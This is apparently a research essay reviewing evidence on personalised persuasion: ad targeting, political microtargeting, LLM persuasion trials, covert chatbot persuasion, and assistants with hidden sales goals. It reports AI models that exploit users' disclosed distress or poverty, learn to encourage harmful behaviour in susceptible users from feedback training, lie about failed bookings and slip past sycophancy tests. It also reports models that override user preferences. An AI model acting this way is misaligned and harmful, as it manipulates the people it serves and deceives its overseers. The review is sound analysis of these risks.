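Women who saw a matching advertisement were 54% more likely to buy than women who saw a mismatched one, but no company would choose to show everybody a mismatched advertisement. With two audiences of equal size, matching would produce about 151 purchases per million women, compared with about 124 from choosing advertisements at random and about 136 from showing everybody the introverts' advertisement. Matching would therefore produce 11% more purchases than the best single advertisement, or 15 more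 per million women.

Even that gain is uncertain. It comes entirely from the extraverts, who made 117 purchases after seeing the advertisement matched to their personality and 90 after seeing the mismatched one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

A comparison with mismatched advertisements always exaggerates the personalisation gain. If we add the results of the two single-advertisement policies, we get the same total as if we add the results of matching and mismatching, because both sums use all four cells of the table. The better single advertisement must therefore do at least as well as the midpoint between matching and mismatching:

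gain over the best single advertisement ≤ ½ × gain over mismatched advertisements

With any two advertisements and two equally large audiences, the advantage of matching is at most half as large when the comparison is with showing everyone the better advertisement instead of with mismatching. For example, if the two personality groups in Carrella and colleagues' studies were equally large, the advantage of 0.15 to 0.22 points for matching advertisements would shrink to at most 0.08 to 0.11 points over showing everyone the better kind.

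Matz and colleagues' second campaign promoted a crossword app to people who scored high or low on openness to experience. Among people low in openness, 96 in 10,000 installed the app after seeing the advertisement written for them, compared with 41 after seeing the other one. Among people high in openness, 48 in 10,000 installed it after seeing their own advertisement, compared with 54 after seeing the other one. Matching beat mismatching by 31% overall, but the company would have done at least as well by showing everybody the advertisement for people low in openness.

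The third campaign promoted a game to a single, mostly introverted audience. A relaxing message written for introverts raised the installation rate to 0.37%, from 0.32% with the company's standard message. This result may help a company write better advertisements for its existing customers, but it does not show that different people need different advertisements.

Matz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they inferred each person's personality from a single like, and a full behavioural record would reveal more. But they chose pages whose fans had unusually extreme personalities, which probably made the differences between audiences larger than among typical users.

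### Did both advertisements reach similar people?

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Facebook's delivery system had not shown the advertisements at random, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience could have reached different people in that audience.

Suppose half of the extraverts are keen shoppers who buy at a rate of 240 per million, whichever advertisement they see, and the other half never buy. If Facebook shows the extraverts' advertisement to an audience that is 60% keen shoppers, the advertisement will produce 144 purchases per million. If keen shoppers make up only 47.5% of the other advertisement's audience, that advertisement will produce 114. These are the rates in the table, even though nobody in this example responds differently to the two advertisements.

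Facebook delivered the crossword advertisements unevenly. Among people low in openness, the advertisement written for them reached 18,210 and the other reached 8,926. Unequal numbers alone do not bias the comparison, but they make it harder to assume that both advertisements reached the same mix of people.

*Reply to Eckles et al* agreed that delivery algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that they were very unlikely to explain this pattern of results. To produce the pattern in the beauty campaign, the algorithm would have had to find better customers for the matching advertisement in both audiences. This is possible, since it searches for good customers separately for each advertisement, but it had only 390 purchases to learn from.

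The same problem affects the tools that platforms offer for comparing advertisements. *The A-B Test Deception* calls it divergent delivery, because the platform shows each advertisement to its own optimised mix of users. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) advises companies to keep using these tools if they only want to predict which advertisement will do best on the same platform with the same settings. But a manipulator who wants to know which message influences a particular person needs to separate the effect of the message from the effect of the platform's choice of audience.

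### What tracking data is worth to advertisers

An experiment at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, provides stronger evidence that personal data is valuable to advertisers. Many online shops report purchases to Meta, which uses these records to predict who will buy after seeing an advertisement. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, measured how much this information was worth to more than 70,000 advertisers.

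They took live campaigns that used the shops' data and withheld each advertisement from a random group of users. For a small part of the traffic, they had Meta choose viewers by their predicted chance of clicking, which it can estimate without the shops' data, and again withheld the advertisements at random. As in Gordon and colleagues' trials, this let them count only the customers gained because of the advertisements.

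With the shops' data, the median cost of winning one extra customer was $38.16. Without the data, it would rise 31% to $49.93, assuming the median loss of effectiveness. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (2023), an earlier presentation of the work, reports that 94% of invited advertisers did not opt out, so the result does not depend on a few enthusiastic companies. The presentation also warns that advertising prices might change if every advertiser lost the data at once.

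Both ways of targeting in the experiment used personal data, since predicting clicks also requires it, so personal data as a whole may be worth more than 31%. But Meta used the data to decide who saw an advertisement and did not change what the advertisement said. An advertiser with a limited budget gains by finding the people an advertisement affects most, even if the same advertisement would work best on everybody.

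This difference matters for forecasts of manipulation. A fraudster who needs a thousand victims, whoever they are, can use the kind of data Meta uses to find receptive people. A government that wants to influence a particular judge cannot switch to an easier target, so it would need to find something that works on that judge.

### Campaign messages

Political campaigns often have to persuade people who would not have chosen to listen. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) analysed 59 randomised experiments and found small effects whatever the message and whoever received it. If an advertisement has a similar average effect on every group, a campaign gains little by choosing its audience, though a few people in each group may still respond strongly.

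The best single message is also a realistic comparison for personalised campaign messages, because many campaigns already test advertisements to find it. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. A campaign that has such results and decides against personalising can send everyone the advertisement that tested best, rather than a random one.

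The clearest evidence that targeting can beat the best single message comes from a 2023 study by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues. According to the MIT News article *Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, the researchers first randomly assigned more than 23,000 people to watch one of many video advertisements or to read only basic information. The advertisements supported either an immigration bill or a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The researchers used the results to identify the best advertisement overall and to train a model that chose advertisements based on a person's characteristics. They then tested the model's choices on more than 5,000 new people, against both the best single advertisement and a randomly chosen one.

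Targeting by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Adding more characteristics, such as age and moral values, did not increase the benefit. The gain also differed greatly between the two policies, basic income and an immigration bill. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that both random and optimised messages moved opinion on basic income, but only targeted messages clearly shifted opinion on the bill.

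A likely reason is that immigration divides Americans by party. An argument that appeals to one side may put off the other, so the best single message has to be a compromise. Personalisation should help most in this situation, but knowing somebody's party is enough to exploit it, and a message that works on tens of millions of Republicans is not an individual causal lever.

Further characteristics may have added nothing because they do not matter much, or because 23,000 people were too few to show how they matter. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company can see whether people buy its goods and keep improving its targeting, while a campaign rarely learns how anybody voted. He concluded that targeting is often worthwhile but is "clearly not mind control".

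Targeting can look more impressive when it is compared with random messages. Harukawa (2021) trained a model to choose the anti-Biden advertisement that would most change each person's preference. The model's choices lowered people's intention to vote for Biden, measured in the same survey, by 7.1 points more than random advertisements did. But the random advertisements included weak ones, so a campaign might have achieved part of this gain by showing everybody the strongest advertisement.

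*Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (LSE Impact Blog, 2025) reports that highly targeted messages on climate policy were also not "a uniquely powerful persuasion weapon", even though different groups prefer different policies and one might expect a single message to do badly.

### Language models with personal data

All these campaigns chose from a fixed set of messages. A language model can write a new message for each person, which might make personal data much more useful. Four studies of political persuasion tested this, and their results appear to conflict.

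*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes online debates in which people faced either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In some debates, GPT-4 received demographic facts about its opponent. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested GPT-4 messages tailored to each reader's demographic and political characteristics. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailored and generic GPT-4 messages about immigration and schools.

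In the largest of the four, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. They tried three ways of using personal data:

- They gave the model the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it.
- They trained the model on successful conversations that included this information and nine further facts, such as age and party.
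- They trained a second model to use the same data to predict which of several possible replies would persuade the person most.

| Study | People | Compared with | Effect of personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Human debaters without personal data | 81.2% higher odds of agreement |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | The best untargeted message | No advantage |
| Argyle and colleagues | 1,862 and 1,819 | A generic message | No clear advantage |
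| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | AI conversations without personal data | 0.43 points more persuasion |

Differences in what the studies compared explain much of the conflict. The other three studies compared AI with AI, while the 81.2% figure comes from comparing GPT-4, which had personal data, with humans who did not. That figure therefore combines the effect of the data with any general advantage GPT-4 had in debating. Without the data, GPT-4 had no statistically clear advantage over humans, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the data made the difference.

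The outcomes also differ. When one side of the comparison was more persuasive than the other, personalised GPT-4 came out ahead 64.4% of the time. Dividing that by the 35.6% of the time it did not gives odds of 1.81, which is 81% above even odds. This does not mean that people changed their minds by 81%, or that 81% more people changed their minds.

Small samples make such estimates unstable. With 900 people, the results were consistent with the odds rising by anywhere from 26% to 161%. Argyle and colleagues designed their studies to detect differences of 2 points or more. Detecting a difference of 0.43 points as reliably would take about 22 times as many people, or around 40,000 per study. Their failure to find an advantage is therefore compatible with the small one that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

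That advantage is small but distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64 points. No method of personalising gained more than 1 point in any of the three experiments. In the published version of the paper, a conversation without personal data had an effect of 8.5 points compared with no persuasive conversation, so personalising increased persuasion by about 5%. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

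These studies do not show what a platform could do with years of behavioural records. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result did not show that personalisation is ineffective, and said that it might be a lower bound on what language models can do. In the conversations, the models could also learn about people from their replies, whether or not they had data beforehand. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing a few things in advance, not what a model gains by adapting during the conversation.

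Studies that match AI-written or AI-selected advertisements to personality tend to report more positive results, but most measure ratings or stated intentions. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion were willing to pay $33 more for an iPhone after seeing an advertisement written for extraverts. For openness, the difference was $19, which could be due to chance. These figures compare people with different personalities, so they do not show how much more a seller would earn by matching advertisements to personality than by showing everyone the single best advertisement.

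*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when they matched their personality. Stafford replotted the results in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* and showed that this effect was small compared with other differences in the data. Some advertisements were rated much more persuasive than others, and some people gave much higher ratings than others whatever they saw.

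### How AI beat expert persuaders

AI can be very persuasive without knowing much about its target. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on a 0–100 scale, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

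| Persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems tried to persuade everybody the same way, by supplying information. They averaged 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to about the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and versions of AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

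Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why more claims went with more persuasion. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may make a case look strong. A third possible explanation, especially relevant to personal levers, is that more claims give a person a better chance of meeting one they find convincing. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of convincing a person. The chance that at least one convinces them is 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. Being able to offer so many arguments reduces the need to predict which one will work.

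Human persuaders also gained little from attending to the individual. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. In the 2025 experiments, telling the models to appeal to the listener's moral values or to use deep canvassing, which draws on people's own experiences, made them less persuasive than the basic instruction did.

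The AI also had an advantage when real money was at stake. People talked to an AI system or to a canvasser whose company had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The researchers told the AI to give everyone concrete facts about what a donation achieves. They did not test whether a personalised appeal would have raised more.

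Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

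In these trials, researchers paid people to hold a conversation on a chosen subject. A chatbot that wants to influence people in everyday use first has to get onto the subject, and Velez and colleagues tested how well this works. They built a chatbot similar to the popular commercial ones and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

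- One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion.
- Another used an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- A third used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Compared with using an ordinary chatbot, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects were equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in support for a monthly payment of $1,500. On the overall opinion scale, the covert effect is about as large as a campaign advertisement's effect on how people rate a candidate.

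Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, although the researchers had chosen the topic because it fits naturally into talk about work and money. After five weeks, a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to every group's app, but 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject.

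The arguments also had little effect on the people they reached. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on those who received at least one persuasive conversation because of the secret instructions. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their opinions did not shift more. The sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open conversation.

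Timing made some difference, because the researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert one. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the covert chatbot's effect was 0.099 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is only suggestive because the researchers had not chosen these people at random.

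A company could tell its chatbot to persuade more forcefully, but people noticed even this restrained attempt. They were somewhat more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and somewhat less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

The experiment tested covert influence, not individual causal levers. The chatbot adapted its side of the argument to each person's opinion, but it did not test which arguments worked on whom, and the researchers did not compare versions with and without personal data. A system with a strong lever already identified for each person might have achieved more with the same few openings.

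Finding such a lever through these conversations would be very slow. Over eight weeks, people whose chatbot argued for basic income averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those whose chatbot argued against it averaged 1.8. In the running example, a person's own record gets half the weight after 200 exposures to each of two messages, which would take about 25 years to collect at that rate.

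## Exploiting weaknesses that people reveal

If a customer tells an airline's chat assistant that money is extremely tight, the assistant doesn't have to pick out that worry from 10,000 candidates in her records or send her hundreds of messages to confirm it. Her disclosure is also current, so the assistant is less likely to act on outdated information.

Her disclosure does not show that exploiting the worry would change what she does. Somebody who is short of money may quickly accept a cheap offer or may examine it more carefully. To predict her reaction, the assistant has to rely on how other people in her situation tend to react. But this group effect can be large when everyone in the group has the same weakness, and a language model has learned from a great deal of text how people behave when they are anxious, lonely or poor.

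### Learning from approval whom to exploit

Training can produce this kind of targeting even if nobody intends it. Developers can train a language model on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so that it gives more of the replies they approve of. Some users approve of replies that harm them. A smoker, for example, may want to hear that there is no point in quitting.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how training on user feedback changes a model's behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used language models to simulate the users and their ratings. In one setting, the assistant acted as a therapist for users with problems such as gambling, drinking or violence. When all the simulated users approved of encouragement, the assistant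 learned to encourage the harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then made most users approve of good advice and only a minority approve of encouragement. The assistant learned to give harmful replies to the susceptible minority and appropriate replies to everyone else, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

An invented example shows why so small a group is enough. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and users approve of honest advice and encouragement at the following rates:

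| Policy | Approval among susceptible users | Approval among other users | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

Training that rewards approval favours the last policy. Its personalisation gain is 80.2 − 79.0 = 1.2 percentage points, the same as in the running example. But here the whole gain comes from 2% of users, whose approval rises by 60 points, whereas in the running example the two messages differ by more than 6 points for only one person in twenty. The small average gains that researchers have measured from personal data therefore do not rule out severe exploitation of a few people.

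The assistant also needs little data to find such a group. A random sample of 2,000 users would contain about 40 susceptible ones. If 20 of them received encouragement and 20 received honest advice, about 18 of the first group and 6 of the second would approve of the reply. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a thousand.

Selective harm increases approval only if the assistant can reliably recognise susceptible users. In the example, encouraging a user raises expected approval only if that user is more than 54% likely to be susceptible. Suppose a warning sign appears in 95% of susceptible users and 5% of others. Because the others are so numerous, only 28% of users with the sign are susceptible, and honest advice still produces higher expected approval for all of them. If the sign appears in only 1% of the others, 66% of users with the sign are susceptible.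 Encouraging them then raises expected approval, although the gain falls to about 0.5 points.

In the experiment, each user came with a short profile, and the profiles of susceptible users clearly described traits such as following suggestions without questioning them. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held when the profiles did not reveal that these users were gullible, so other differences between the profiles were presumably enough to identify them.

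### A type of person, not an individual

The assistant in the therapy setting learned from many simulated users that people with certain kinds of profile approve of encouragement, then treated new users with similar profiles the same way. It did not discover what moved any particular user. Each conversation had only one message and one reply, so the assistant could not try something on a user, observe the result and adjust, as a bandit algorithm does. Williams and colleagues point out that training a separate component of the model for each user would personalise its behaviour more finely. They expect this to make the problem worse but did not test it.

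The use of simulated users also limits what we can infer about real people. The researchers decided that some users would reward harmful replies and gave those users recognisable profiles. The experiment shows that training can find such a link between profile and behaviour when it exists, but not how common the link is or how clearly it shows in what real users write. Williams and colleagues reply that the danger requires only a small minority of such users, and it is reasonable to assume that a service with millions of users has such a minority.

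Adding safety examples to the training data did little to remove the behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but where the assistant had learned to lie about failed bookings, filtering led it to discourage users from booking instead. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) could also miss the behaviour. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on these tests than the original. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from the simulated ratings.

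Some weaknesses are so common that a system can exploit them without identifying who has them. For example, an assistant that benefits from people's liking for approval can flatter everyone. Cheng et al. (2026) found that AI models endorse the actions of people who ask for personal advice 49% more often than humans do.

### Customer assistants with a hidden sales goal

A company can give the assistant on its website a sales goal that customers never see. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants exploit what customers disclose to pursue such a goal. They collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in 540 everyday scenarios, including health, insurance, travel and employment decisions.

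For each scenario, the model first recommended one of two options 20 times. If it clearly preferred one, promoting the other became the company's goal. In one case, a customer had to choose between a $150 travel voucher and a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When its goal was to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

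The customer's message contained one of four disclosures or a matching statement of the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Two language models then judged whether each reply used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to choose the company's option, decide quickly or stop asking others. Jiang and colleagues calculated the targeting effect as follows:

targeting effect = rise in exploitation after a disclosure of weakness − rise after the opposite statement

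Suppose giving an assistant a sales goal raises the share of exploitative replies from 5% to 25% when money is tight, and from 5% to 15% when it isn't. The targeting effect is the difference between these rises, 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. Subtracting the second rise removes the effect of the assistant being pushier with everyone.

The table gives the measured effects in percentage points. In the columns headed "with reward", the assistant also received a score for success and instructions to consider the customer's beliefs, wishes and fears.

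| Customer's disclosure | Open models | Open models, with reward | Closed models | Closed models, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 | 11.6 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| Financial strain | 10.4 | 15.8 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 | −8.4 | −6.8 | −8.2 |
| Nobody to talk to | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

Distress and financial strain made exploitation more common, but knowing little made it less common, possibly because an assistant can also exploit confidence. For example, it can tell customers who understand cars that they can skip an independent inspection. Having nobody to talk to made almost no difference.

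The effect of a disclosure also depended on what the company wanted. In the open models, distress raised exploitation by 14.5 points when the goal was to sell a costlier or faster option, but by only 1.7 points when the goal was to skip a protective step. Financial strain showed the opposite pattern, raising exploitation by 5.7 points for the first goal and 12.7 for the second. This makes sense, since skipping a safeguard often saves money, while a costlier or faster option can seem to offer an anxious person quick relief.

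The assistants also matched their arguments to the type of weakness. Of the sentences that exploited distress, about 70% offered emotional relief. Of those that exploited financial strain, about three quarters presented the cost as a saving or an investment. For each kind of disclosure, open and closed models used the same tactic most often. They needed no record of the particular customer to choose these arguments, because they had already learned which arguments go with which weaknesses in people generally.

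Models differed greatly in how often they followed the sales goal. The nine open models promoted the company's option in 54.1% of replies with a sales goal and 13.9% without one. The three Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, did so in at most 2.1% of replies under any version of the instructions. GPT-5.4-mini followed the goal in 31.3% of replies but exploited financial strain less often than its opposite. It advised one customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

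However, newer models are not always safer. In the newest Gemini model, distress raised exploitation by 19.4 points and financial strain raised it by 21.6. Jiang and colleagues conclude from the two GPT models that developers can build effective safeguards.

### Weaknesses that appear in context

Customers may reveal their circumstances without mentioning them directly. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes 325,000 experiments with 13 models acting as personal shopping and advice agents. Without being told to, the agents inferred their users' wealth from other information and changed their recommendations accordingly. In most cases, they overrode users' preferences and steered wealthier users towards more expensive products.

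Hiding individual facts did not hide the user's wealth, because other details also pointed to it. It is therefore difficult to protect people by deleting one sensitive field from their records. But millions of people are similarly wealthy, and inferring a person's wealth does not reveal how that person will respond to an expensive recommendation.

### What the assistants' words leave open

Jiang and colleagues measured what assistants wrote but did not measure how customers responded. A customer who needs money may notice that a $150 voucher is worth less than a $420 refund, and may trust the assistant less for using her situation as an argument. The researchers cite a study of 10,101 participants in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it manipulated.

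The scenarios were also artificial and limited to one message, one reply and two options. The two judging models agreed less about exploitation than about whether a reply promoted the company's option. But when two human annotators agreed about exploitation, the models' shared verdict matched theirs 96% of the time.

Exploitation can be hard to tell from sympathy. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish exploitative sales replies from ordinary ones and tested them on sets with equal numbers of each. The best classifier was right 79% of the time when it had only the reply and 83% when it also had the customer's message. It missed more exploitative replies when the customer had disclosed a weakness than when the customer had stated the opposite. This may be because a comforting reply to an anxious customer also mentions the anxiety, so its wording overlaps with that of a reply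 that exploits the anxiety.

### How people respond to advisers with hidden objectives

Sabour and colleagues measured how AI advisers with hidden objectives affect people's preferences. Each participant in their trial considered three hypothetical problems, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an adviser based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

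For the emotional problems, participants shifted towards a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the adviser had a hidden objective and in 12.8% when it was neutral. For purchases, the figure was about 60% with a hidden objective. The preprint gives both 28.3% and 35.8% for the neutral adviser, but the difference is large in either case.

The final version appeared in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), it reports that hidden objectives multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by five to eight. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) misreports this as people choosing bad options five to eight times more often. In the preprint's figures for emotional problems, the odds of a harmful shift rise fivefold, from 0.128/0.872 to 0.423/0.577, but harmful shifts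 become only 3.3 times as common.

Most participants still called the manipulative advisers helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% did so for the adviser with only a hidden objective and 78.9% for the one that also had a list of psychological tactics. Without prompting, 13.2% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the first adviser and 28.9% in the second. The tactics may therefore have made the manipulation easier to recognise.

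These large effects don't show that exploiting personal weaknesses works. All the advisers, including the neutral one, had the participant's personality scores, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the scores. The researchers also used invented problems and excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions. In the purchase scenarios, participants with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts, but the researchers examined many characteristics, and some would show such a link by chance.

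Two further studies suggest that an adviser can have a large influence without finding a weakness specific to the person. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The experts didn't know this, and in the analytical decisions they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since it made an honest case for a defensible option. But the influence could not have come from matching the option to the expert, because the option was chosen at random.

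*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes the other study, in which Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people choose real e-books in two experiments. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random. A chatbot that actively promoted these books led many more people to choose one than traditional placement in search results did. When the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of their book, they found no significant sign that the persuaded participants valued their books less.

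Jiang and colleagues showed that customer assistants use the weaknesses customers disclose, but did not test the effect on customers. Sabour and colleagues did study effects on people and found that an adviser's hidden objectives affect them, but did not vary whether the adviser exploited a weakness. The two studies therefore leave open how much more an exploitative argument would influence a distressed or poor customer than an ordinary sales pitch would.

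### Heart rate and pupil size

Sensors could reveal a reaction that a person never puts into words. In posts, trevor predicted that platforms would combine heart rate and eye movements with other behavioural data. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this idea in *Sensed but Not Told*.

Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. The chatbot received the measurements in two of the conversations. Participants learned this only after their first two conversations.

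Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 1.07. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive with it than without it. The gap narrowed to 0.33 points once they knew, but they always found out halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity may have contributed.

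The comparison does not isolate the value of the signals. When the chatbot received them, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. When the researchers removed the signals, they removed these instructions as well:

| | With instructions to infer and adapt | Without these instructions |
|---|---|---|
| With signals | 53% of conversations moved towards the chatbot | Not tested for persuasion |
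| Without signals | Not tested for persuasion | 26% of conversations moved towards the chatbot |

The instructions alone might have produced the whole difference. A chatbot without sensors can still infer somebody's mood from their words, and it can change its style without inferring anything. On average, 67.9% of the chatbot's replies in a conversation contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 91.9% with sensing off. If people find statements more persuasive than questions, a company could get the same benefit by giving every user a more assertive chatbot.

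A small pilot tested all four combinations of emotional signals and instructions to use them, but it measured only whether replies looked adapted to the person's emotions. Four researchers saw such adaptation in 99.6% of judgements when the chatbot had both, 15.1% when it had only instructions and 2.8% when it had only signals. The signals therefore changed what the chatbot wrote when it had instructions to use them. But a reply can look adapted without being more persuasive, and the chatbot may have misread the person's state.

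Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the chatbot the same instructions in every conversation but sometimes supplying another person's measurements. If people's own measurements worked no better than a stranger's, the benefit would have come from the instructions or the conversational style those instructions produced. If their own measurements worked better, the chatbot would have gained useful information about each person's current state. It would still have relied on a general idea of what a faster heartbeat or wider pupils mean, because in this study it had no earlier record of how each person's body and opinions changed together.

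## Forecasting and testing targeted manipulation

An AI system could become very good at changing minds without finding anyone's individual causal lever. It might argue better than people do, or keep someone company for so long that they come to trust it. Forecasts of AI persuasion often mix these possibilities together, which makes it easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

### Persuasion tools, companions and assistants

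In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) speculated about six technologies that could influence people or machines. Four are software aimed at people: tools that analyse which propaganda works, personalised news feeds, chatbots, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. The other two are drugs that make people suggestible and inputs that make an AI system agree to anything.

The coach depends most clearly on personal data, because it would receive everything its owner knows about the target. But in Kokotajlo's imagined example of its output, the success rates are group effects, drawn from millions of conversations with people in the target's demographic group. The forecast requires a system that learns well from many people, and it could still hold if individual levers turned out to be rare.

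Kokotajlo presumes that an input forcing agreement would not work on humans. It would work better on an AI system because an attacker could steal a copy and experiment on it until something succeeded. The attacker could start two copies from exactly the same state, give message A to one and message B to the other, and compare the results. Nobody can do this with a person, so the effect of a message on one person on a single occasion stays hidden.

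Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and thought that even small improvements would matter. If a tool made people 10% more likely to pass on an idea, the tenth round of sharing would reach about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as many new people as it would without the tool. This average gain requires no knowledge of any individual.

Since 2020, chatbots have improved at least as much as Kokotajlo thought possible. There is much less evidence that knowing about the target makes them more persuasive. In the largest experiment so far, personal data increased persuasion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, although the models received only a few facts about each person.

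Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, estimated the probability that each of three more precisely defined systems would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI can carry out long-term strategic plans.

| System | What would count as success with half of the people who try it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They know that it may lie and fake videos, but after talking to it they trust it over other sources for the next few days | 15% |
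| Companion | After some months, they have an emotional bond with it, and it influences their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They prefer its advice to their friends' and let it filter most of the information they receive | 30% |

Barnes called these numbers "very made-up" and expected them to change with more thought.

The companion and the assistant are tailored to one person, but their influence would come mainly from time and trust. Barnes argued that the amount of personal attention a human persuader can give limits existing persuasion, and that an AI system would remove this limit. An assistant can earn trust by being right about train times and recipes, which works on nearly everybody. For the highly competent persuader, Barnes guessed that fairly standard tactics, such as rhetorical flourish and pretending to belong to the target's group,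 would be quite effective on most people.

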